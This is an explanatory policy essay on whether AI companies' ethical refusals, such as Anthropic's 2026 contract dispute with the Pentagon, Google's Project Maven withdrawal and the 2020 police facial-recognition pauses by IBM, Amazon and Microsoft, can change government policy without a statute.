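# Whether AI companies' ethical refusals can shape government policy without a law

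## What a refusal is, and what would count as shaping policy

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes refuse to sell it to governments for a particular purpose, even though the law would allow the sale. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, rejected changes to a government contract that would have removed its bans on use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. No US statute completely prohibited either use. President Donald Trump responded on 27 February by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Can a refusal like this change what a government does when no law backs it?

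Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a country's own residents in bulk, without individual suspicion. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted to decide on such uses itself. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department on 9 January to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. A contract with that term lets the department use a model in any way the law does not forbid.

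### Four forms of refusal

A refusal is a company's decision, for an ethical reason, not to supply a product or not to permit some use of it. Leaving a market because the margins are poor does not count, though outsiders often cannot tell ethical motives from commercial ones. The firmest refusals, called red lines, cover uses that a company says it will not permit whatever the customer offers or threatens. The value of a red line depends on the form the company gives it.

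| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody directly; staff, customers and the press can embarrass the company | The company, at any time |
| Usage policy | The company, by suspending the customer | The company, by rewriting the policy or granting an exception |
| Negotiated contract term | The company or the government, as parties to the contract | Both together, by amendment; the government alone, by ending the contract |
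| Technical block | The company, through software that acts at the moment of use | The company; sometimes a customer who holds a copy of the model |

A public pledge is a voluntary commitment, which means that no statute requires it and the company can withdraw it. Consumer-protection and securities laws punish some false statements, but a company that openly withdraws a pledge usually hasn't lied.

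Usage policies, the written rules on what customers may do with a product, bind customers only because they agree to them, and the rules vary a lot between companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that five developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had published by November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had categories on developing weapons and on surveillance and law enforcement. DeepSeek, Google and xAI had neither, although Google had a clause about tracking people without consent. Developers also changed their terms at irregular intervals. A government buyer may negotiate different terms from those published, so the comparison is a poor guide to what any army has agreed to. It does suggest that few companies had written rules that could conflict with what an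 official wanted to do.

A negotiated term gives the company a limited legal claim if the government breaks it. US agencies can generally end a contract "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the supplier, and a company that sues over a breach can normally win money but not an order to stop the use. A citizen who fears the surveillance is not a party to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. The company also has to find out about the breach, and on a classified network it may see very little of what the government does.

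The last form of refusal is a technical block, which can be a model trained to decline certain requests, a filter that catches them, or a service that the company does not connect to the customer's network. A company can enforce a block without going to court, but a determined user may get round it, and a customer running the model on its own machines may be able to retrain it. Even so, officials seem to take this form the most seriously. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies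 that have repeatedly acted against the policy, and any exception can last a year at most.

### Five routes from a refusal to a government

A refusal shapes policy most bluntly by cutting off supply, so that an agency cannot act because nobody will sell it what it needs. This works only while the agency cannot quickly replace the refusing supplier with one that accepts the use. An agency that already has several suppliers loses less when one refuses. In the June memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly.

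A company that refuses in public tells legislators and voters about an agency request they may not have known about. This doesn't require market power, so a small firm could do it as well as a large one. It risks making officials less willing to drop the request, since few of them want to be seen giving way to a contractor.

A refusal can also set an example that makes it easier for managers at other firms to refuse. If enough of them do, the government will start to have trouble getting what it needs. But other firms may instead see a chance to win the contract themselves. Both reactions are rational, and which is more common probably depends on how much the firms' own staff and customers care about the issue.

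A company that refuses usually has little to sue over unless the government punishes it, for example by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work. Judges then decide whether the government may punish the refusal. They need not decide whether the weapon or the surveillance is lawful, so a company can win in court without changing the policy on the disputed use.

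The last route is through the wording of legislation. A company has to describe a use in order to refuse it, and someone drafting a bill can use a description that has already held up under review by contract lawyers. This route is slow and easy to miss, but it may be the only one by which a refusal outlasts the contract it concerned.

### Four levels of effect

If one of these routes works, the effect can appear in the terms of a single purchase, in a department's own rules, in a court ruling or in a statute.

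A change to one purchase contract binds the two parties until that contract ends, and the next contract may omit it. A department's rules cover all its purchases and officers, but the department can rewrite them. A court ruling binds the government in the case at hand, and a higher court's reasoning binds the courts below it, but a preliminary order may last only until the trial. A statute holds until Congress repeals or amends it, and officials cannot waive it unless Congress has given them that power.

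Lawyers call a rule binding if the people under it have a legal duty to follow it, and non-binding if it only declares what they intend. Department rules fall between the two. An officer who ignores one can face discipline, but an outsider usually cannot take the department to court for breaking it. The closing provisions of Trump's memorandum, for example, state that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Agencies must obey it because the president is their superior, and a later president can quickly revoke it.

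The direction of the change matters as well as its level. A refusal could push a government towards stricter limits on itself or on suppliers who refuse. The second outcome is also an effect on policy, though one the company would not want.

### Telling cause from sequence

Plenty of things happen after a refusal without happening because of it. Four tests help to separate the two.

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but it proves the least. A policy change that came before the refusal cannot be its result. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" instruction seven weeks before Trump's order against Anthropic, so neither the order nor the uproar around it can explain the instruction.

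Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence if the words are distinctive and the company used them first. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons. As Liang points out, that phrase was already in the Pentagon's directive, so its use in the draft is not evidence of a company's influence.

The next kind of evidence is officials' stated reasons, which are useful but easy to misstate. A minister may credit a company to look responsive or deny its influence to look strong. An internal memo from the time is better evidence than a speech a year later.

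The hardest test is whether the policy would have changed without the refusal. Earlier drafts of the policy can help answer this, as can comparisons with similar agencies or countries where no company refused. A refusal can pass the other tests and fail this one, because a single scandal may lead a company to refuse and a legislature to act in the same month without either influencing the other.

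In an invented case, Orrin Systems sells translation software to a border agency. In March it refuses to let the agency use the software to guess travellers' political opinions. In June the agency issues a rule against "automated inference of political opinion" unless a supervisor approves it in writing. The timing is consistent with Orrin having influenced the rule, and Orrin had used the same phrase in its public statement. But the phrase also appears in the country's data-protection act, where the agency's lawyers could have found it. The head of the agency tells a parliamentary committee that the rule was a response to an audit from the previous November. A draft from January already contains the prohibition, but not the exception for written approval, which Orrin had proposed in a letter in March.

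Orrin did not cause the rule, but it may well have caused one clause of that departmental rule, and that clause loosens the prohibition. If the agency meanwhile bought the same software from a competitor, loss of supply played no part, and Orrin's letter had more effect than its refusal.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

The "what would have happened anyway" test needs a starting point. For weapons, that is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an internal Pentagon policy from 2012. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the directive, Scharre (2023), who led the original drafting group, called the January 2023 version the first major update.

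The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports on this point. The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person picks the target or group of targets, as with many guided missiles. With a supervised autonomous weapon, the machine picks the target while a person watches and can stop it. With a fully autonomous weapon, the machine selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

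Designers of all these weapons must make sure that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People can exercise this judgment without controlling the weapon at the moment it fires. In its note on the Anthropic dispute, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". A commander who studies a stretch of desert, concludes that only enemy tanks are in it and launches a drone that finds and strikes them by itself may meet the directive's requirement, but Anthropic's restriction would still have excluded its model from that drone.

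The directive constrains weapons programs mainly through procedure. Covered weapons must pass tests under realistic conditions, and must pass them again if machine learning changes how the system operates. Weapons that need the senior review must be approved twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve. Before fielding, the first two must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

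It is hard to say how often the review has stopped anything. A decade after the directive appeared, no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review since the directive's update.

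Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, and wanted tighter limits on waivers. The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. That last exclusion matters to a company selling language models, whose product is more likely to sort intelligence or suggest targets than to steer a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

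Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending and complained that people keep confusing the existing categories.

Congress has legislated around the directive, mostly to make sure it hears about changes, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Pentagon must report any change to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, file an annual report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons. Since the act for fiscal 2026, it must also report each waiver within 30 days, with the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year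 2026, Section 1061* extends the duty to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by renaming the policy. These reporting duties are binding, but none of them forbids a weapon.

International rules are even less binding. In November 2023 the US State Department issued a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

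### Surveillance and data that anyone can buy

More law covers surveillance, but it leaves a large gap. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and investigators normally need a warrant to read someone's messages or search a home. For decades, though, courts have held that people lose most of that protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring a warrant for a week or more of location records from a phone company.

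In *Carpenter* the government had compelled the company to hand over the records, whereas an agency that buys location data from a broker doesn't compel anyone. The broker got the data from phone apps whose users tapped "agree", and it will sell to an advertiser or a hedge fund on similar terms. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. The statute that bars phone and internet providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government generally does not cover brokers, because they don't provide phone or internet service to the people in their files. Under the Pentagon's intelligence rules, information that the public can buy is considered publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

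No general statute requires an agency to get a warrant before analysing data it has bought. Labour used to limit this analysis in practice. An agency might have the movements of millions of phones but only enough analysts to follow a few hundred. A language model can link those movements to purchases, addresses and social media posts, and write a profile of each person, at a cost low enough to make doing this for everybody conceivable. Many privacy lawyers think the reasoning in *Carpenter* should cover this practice. Until a court or Congress agrees, an agency can reasonably argue that the practice is lawful, and that argument is enough to permit it under an "any lawful use" term.

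Trump's June memorandum does not close this gap. It bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that adds little to existing law when a practice is already authorised and arguably lawful. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismissed such assurances as "lip service". In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before obtaining many kinds of data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it.

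## Google and Project Maven, 2018–2025

In June 2018 Google decided to give up its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon, which thousands of its employees had objected to. Twenty months later the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for its use of AI, and some of the people involved linked the two events. If a company's refusal has ever moved the department towards stricter rules without a statute, this one is a likely candidate.

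### What Maven did with drone footage

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff had people label objects in still images, about 150,000 images by December, and trained software on the labels until it could pick out similar objects in new footage. Analysts could then go straight to the moments the software had flagged. Defense officials stressed that this only lightened the analysts' workload, but they also acknowledged, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), that the final aim was to make the military better at its job, which sometimes means killing people.

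Accounts of Google's part differ. Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*, following the technology site Gizmodo, said Google supplied programming kits for TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software. The protesting employees thought Google's role was much larger. Their letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), described a "customised AI surveillance engine" for wide-area motion imagery, which is video from cameras that film a large area at once. According to Kogan Page's *Ethical data putting principles into practice*, Google first told staff that the deal was worth $9 million, while forecasts ran to about $250 million.

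How much Google could withhold depended on what it supplied. The Pentagon could have kept using TensorFlow whatever Google decided, because Google gives the software away. If the employees' description was right, Google could at least withdraw its engineers.

### The protest

Gizmodo revealed Google's Project Maven contract in March 2018. In a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, employees asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The Washington Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed by 4 April. The total later reached about 4,000, or roughly one in twenty people at Google's parent company.

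Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting, and the company called its work "non-offensive". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* records that a spokesman added that most people had signed the protest letter before Google could explain the situation. That may be true of the first 3,100 people, but several hundred more signed afterwards.

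In May 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) relayed Gizmodo's report that some employees had quit. Gizmodo put the number at about a dozen, so Defense One's later statement that employees resigned "en masse" is an exaggeration. Google could easily do without a dozen people, but its managers may have worried more that machine-learning specialists might follow them or never apply.

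Google told staff at the start of June that it would not renew the contract. It continued the work, however, because the contract ran until 2019, as The Salt Lake Tribune's *When it comes to AI and weapons, the tech world needs philosophers* (2018) noted. The Pentagon therefore had months to find another contractor.

### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai published Google's AI Principles days later, on 7 June. Google set itself seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listed four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy". It ruled out weapons and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose goes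 against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This list might not have kept Google out of Maven. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of software that finds trucks in video. Whether the software "directly" facilitates an injury depends on how many people make decisions between the software flagging a truck and someone firing a missile, and Google had already called the work non-offensive. The surveillance exclusion was even looser, because Google did not say which norms it meant and governments disagree widely about what spying is acceptable.

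The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology and got much less. Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, liked much of the principles but regretted in *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018) that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review. Without that review, Google alone would decide whether a borderline contract fitted the list.

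### Maven without Google

The Pentagon replaced Google without much trouble. Palantir, a data-analysis company long experienced in intelligence work, took over, and the contractor ECS Federal, which had led Maven's AI integration since 2017, stayed on. At least 21 private companies have worked on the project, including Amazon, Microsoft and the weapons start-up Anduril, which joined the year Google announced its exit. The AI firm Xnor.ai also withdrew in January 2020, when Apple bought it and immediately cancelled its Maven work, according to The Washington Times (2020).

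Neither departure reduced Maven's budget. The project started with $70 million and received $221 million in fiscal 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* reported that the Trump administration requested $800 million in fiscal 2021 for Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's lead AI office.

By 2022 the program had also expanded beyond drone video to take in captured enemy material, maritime intelligence and publicly available information. Its users now view all of this on one screen in Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System. Yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. An operator can approve a target, rank its priority and send the decision to fire directly to a weapon. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, combined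 179 data sources.

The Pentagon credits Maven with helping to choose targets for US air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. NATO bought its own version in March 2025. Two months later the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven Smart System contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, through 2029. By then the system included large language models, and Anthropic's Claude was one of the models it used until the 2026 dispute. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, still called Maven a flagship project in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven's transfer in March 2026 to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office that autumn on Trump's orders, according to Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

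Google's refusal failed to cut off the military's supply of AI. It may have slowed Maven for a while, but the military now has a far more capable version of what the protesters feared. The work also passed to companies that wanted it, whose managers had less reason than Google's to ask awkward questions about it.

### Did the refusal produce the Pentagon's ethics principles?

The better argument for Google's influence concerns the Pentagon's own rules. In July 2018, a month after Google's decision, Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, then chaired the board, an independent advisory committee.

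Over 15 months the board consulted more than 100 experts. It held three sets of closed discussions and two public hearings, and in a classified session a "red team" looked for weaknesses in the draft. Participants included the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, human-rights lawyers, retired generals and Google employees. Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI, also took part; he would later lead Anthropic into its own dispute with the Pentagon. The board unanimously approved five principles in October 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them, with changes, on 24 February 2020.

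Several observers credited the revolt at Google with helping to prompt the Pentagon's AI principles. Klare (2019) wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had requested the principles after the revolt, and that Pentagon leaders feared more resistance from companies whose talent they needed. Defense One called the effort "in part" a response to Maven. Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director, told the same outlet that showing caution and rigour would address many of the concerns of "partners and potential partners".

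The most useful evidence comes from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven during the protest and ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by 2020. He told reporters that if the Pentagon had had the ethical principles it adopted that year when it launched Maven, and had been open about its aims, "maybe we would have had a different outcome". AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) quoted him and described the measure as an attempt to persuade technology giants to work with the military. Shanahan had an interest in presenting the dispute as a failure of communication, which is easier to fix than a moral disagreement. Still, he was talking specifically about Google's refusal, and he plainly thought the principles addressed it.

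But Marcuse also said the demand for principles came from within the department, in particular from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and had Mattis's "full and enthusiastic" support. That doesn't rule out Google's influence, since Deasy and Mattis could have wanted principles because they had just lost Google. But the Pentagon's interest in AI policy predated Google's refusal. Mattis had urged Trump in May 2018 to create a national AI strategy, and the department had been writing rules on autonomous weapons since 2012.

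The official explanations omit Google. In the supporting document to its recommendations, the Defense Innovation Board gave four reasons for acting: the high stakes of the technology, the contest with authoritarian states over norms, the need for trust, and the chance to work more closely with universities and companies. It said the Pentagon's ties with those groups had begun to weaken thirty years earlier, well before Maven. It also said its work supported a duty in the fiscal 2019 NDAA, under which a senior official had to develop ethical and legal policies for AI. Trump signed that act in August 2018, so a duty under it cannot have prompted the July request, although the bill was already moving through Congress. Even without Google, the department would soon have had a legal reason to write AI ethics policies.

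The wording of the five principles doesn't suggest Google's influence either. The first uses the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment", which echoes the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The board's concern with bias resembles one of Google's seven objectives, but many organisations were publishing similar lists by then, and the board's staff had surveyed them. Nothing in the principles corresponds to Google's exclusions.

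Google's refusal probably made the Pentagon act sooner, and it gave officials an audience to reassure. It is much harder to argue that the department would have had no principles without it, or that Google affected what those principles required. The employees' role is also hard to separate from the company's, since officials were worried about engineers as well as contracts.

### What the principles require

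The five principles apply to all of the department's AI, in combat and outside it. They commit the Pentagon to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its lawyers changed the board's text before Esper adopted it:

| Principle | Board's text, October 2019 | Pentagon's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
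| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would harm people | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" must understand the technology | "relevant personnel" must understand it |
| Reliable | Testing of "safety, security, and robustness" | Testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |

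Some of the edits made the text firmer. "Will" is stronger than "should", and Shanahan pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts". The edit in the last row was the contentious one. Klare recounts that some board members thought an earlier draft left too much to chance, so the board added the words "human or automated" as a compromise. The Pentagon removed them. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* requires that it be possible to switch off a misbehaving system, but it does not say that a person must be able to do it.

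None of the principles bans a weapon or a kind of surveillance. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* says that they were not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had taken part in the board's discussions, worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" because the word "appropriate" can mean so many things. Shanahan replied that they were broad on purpose, since specific restrictions could go out of date and constrain soldiers. According to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, which carried both views, he also said the principles were already helping to win back support from technology companies. The principles could do that without stopping any project the companies had disliked.

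The principles remain in place on paper, though the officials who wrote them have left. GAO found in October 2026 that they still formed the basis of the department's "Responsible AI" program, but that the program lacked staff and clear responsibilities. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told the auditors AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely. The department's leaders had meanwhile lost enthusiasm. Defense One (2026) noted that the responsible AI section of their January 2026 strategy for military AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

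### Google deletes its exclusions

Google kept its list for more than six years. In a 2020 update, it still cited the list as a clear guide to what it would not build, and mentioned its decision not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. So the principles probably had some influence inside the company, although managers could have made the facial recognition decision without them.

In February 2025 Google removed the whole list of excluded applications, including weapons and surveillance, from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change in a blog post. They argued that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. DeepLearning.AI's *Google revises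 AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* (2025) reports that the revised principles emphasise "bold innovation" and that Google published a report on its testing and risk management alongside them. Google still promised human oversight in line with international law and human rights.

All Tech Is Human's *A Vanishing Act* criticised the removal by separating what Google had promised to do from what it had promised not to do. A promise to do socially beneficial work leaves plenty of room for judgment, since almost any project has some social benefit, whereas outsiders can more easily check whether a company is doing something it promised not to do. Although vague, the weapons exclusion would have let an employee or a journalist ask why Google was selling a targeting system, a question that Google could answer after February 2025 by saying that the benefits outweighed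 the risks.

The employees who had accepted the list in 2018 as a settlement had no vote on the change. Google could argue that it had kept its word, because it had originally stated "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A pledge of this kind reflects what a company's managers currently think is in the company's interest. In 2018 the known loss from keeping it was a small contract, while refusing the employees might have driven away a lot of talent. By 2025 the military market was much larger. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These events are consistent with a commercial motive for the deletion, but also with the motive that Hassabis and Manyika gave.

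In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth said that staff could use the platform to research, format documents and "even analyze video or imagery". Under the January strategy, the department aimed to offer Gemini and Grok at higher security levels, including classified ones.

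Google probably could have supplied GenAI.mil without deleting its exclusions. It had always reserved the right to do non-weapons work for the military, and the principal purpose of a general assistant is not to injure anyone, even if an officer uses it to study drone footage. The weapons exclusion suited a time when companies built a separate system for each task, whereas the customer decides the purpose of a general-purpose model after buying it. The deletion mattered more for Google's 2026 agreements with the Pentagon. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that about 600 employees asked Pichai in April of that year to block classified deals, citing lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Between 2018 and 2025, employees could have cited company rules against both, but Google had since deleted them.

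## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling facial recognition to police, 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of facial recognition within four days of one another in June 2020. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May, and protests against police racism had spread across the United States. Google was already declining to sell general-purpose facial recognition. It had responded to critics of Maven by writing its own rules, but the other three companies also wanted rules from Congress, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a national law existed. Congress still hasn't passed a general statute on police use of the technology.

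### Three announcements in four days

IBM (2020) announced its decision first, in a letter to five members of Congress on 8 June. Chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed the use of anyone's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He proposed a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, but didn't ask for a ban. He also wanted vendors and users to test AI for bias and have the tests audited. The letter did not define "general purpose". IBM kept supporting existing clients, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

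Two days later Amazon barred police for one year from using the facial recognition in Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images and video. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon wrote that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" and hoped a year would give it enough time to pass rules. Congress had still not passed them by May 2021, when Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

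Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He acknowledged in an interview that the company had no such customers at the time (*Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). Amazon did have police customers, including the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the first agencies to use Rekognition. The office suspended its use after Amazon's announcement.

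The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned against police use of Amazon's Rekognition for more than two years, and nearly 100 other organisations joined it in 2018, as the ACLU recalled in 2021. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about the software on 27 May 2020, two weeks before the pause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. This earlier pressure had not been enough by itself, and the pause probably came when it did because of the protests.

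### What the studies of error rates measured

Neither IBM's letter nor Amazon's statement cited a study, but two bodies of research had shaped the argument. The better known one concerned software that guesses whether a face is male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen to balance women and men and dark and light skin. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. The researchers ran the photographs through three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

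A 2019 follow-up by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Amazon's Rekognition also mistook darker-skinned women for men, while making almost no errors on light-skinned men. Amazon never conceded that the software was biased, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*.

The facial recognition software that police use turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and it can get an innocent person arrested. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured such errors for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million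 people. The images came from mugshots, visa and immigration files and border crossings.

False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. In US mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. False negative rates, which measure how often the software misses a true match, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

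The same researchers complained that people kept citing the gender studies as evidence about facial recognition, which those studies had not tested. They also found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasised this side of the results and argued that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported. The algorithms varied so much that both readings fit the data, and a police department would have to know how its own algorithm performed.

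In many investigations, facial recognition software has no match threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the suspect is in the database. An officer then picks one or rejects them all. Grother and colleagues pointed out that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate don't matter in this mode, and that people are often bad at comparing the faces.

An objection based on error rates also weakens as the software improves. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted in Fortune (2020) that Amazon would spend the year making Rekognition more accurate, and so more effective for surveillance, and would then lobby for rules that suited the industry. The lobbying prediction doesn't account for Amazon's decision to keep the pause after the year ended.

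### What the refusals left out

None of the three companies clearly ruled out sales to federal agencies. A week after Microsoft's promise, the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* revealed that the company had tried to sell its facial recognition software to the Drug Enforcement Administration from September 2017 to December 2018, giving demonstrations and a training session. The agency tried the software but had not bought it by November 2018, partly because of the criticism of the FBI's use of facial recognition. Microsoft would not tell the ACLU whether its new promise covered agencies like the DEA.

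Amazon's pause was narrower than it had sounded. Web archives show that from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement, the company's terms limited the pause to "criminal investigations", according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The entry mentioned finding nudity, weapons and explosives in images, but not faces. Amazon denied any breach, but didn't answer Computer Weekly's question about whether the pause applied to the FBI.

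Amazon's current terms suggest that its ban may not cover every law enforcement agency. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, bars "police departments" from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. But the same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use it in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on a match, and the agency must publicly disclose how it uses facial recognition. These conditions would have little purpose if the ban already covered every such agency.

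Resellers and contractors raise a similar problem. Microsoft prohibits use of its Azure service "by or for" US police departments, which should cover a contractor that runs searches on their behalf, but Amazon's clause covers only use "by" police.

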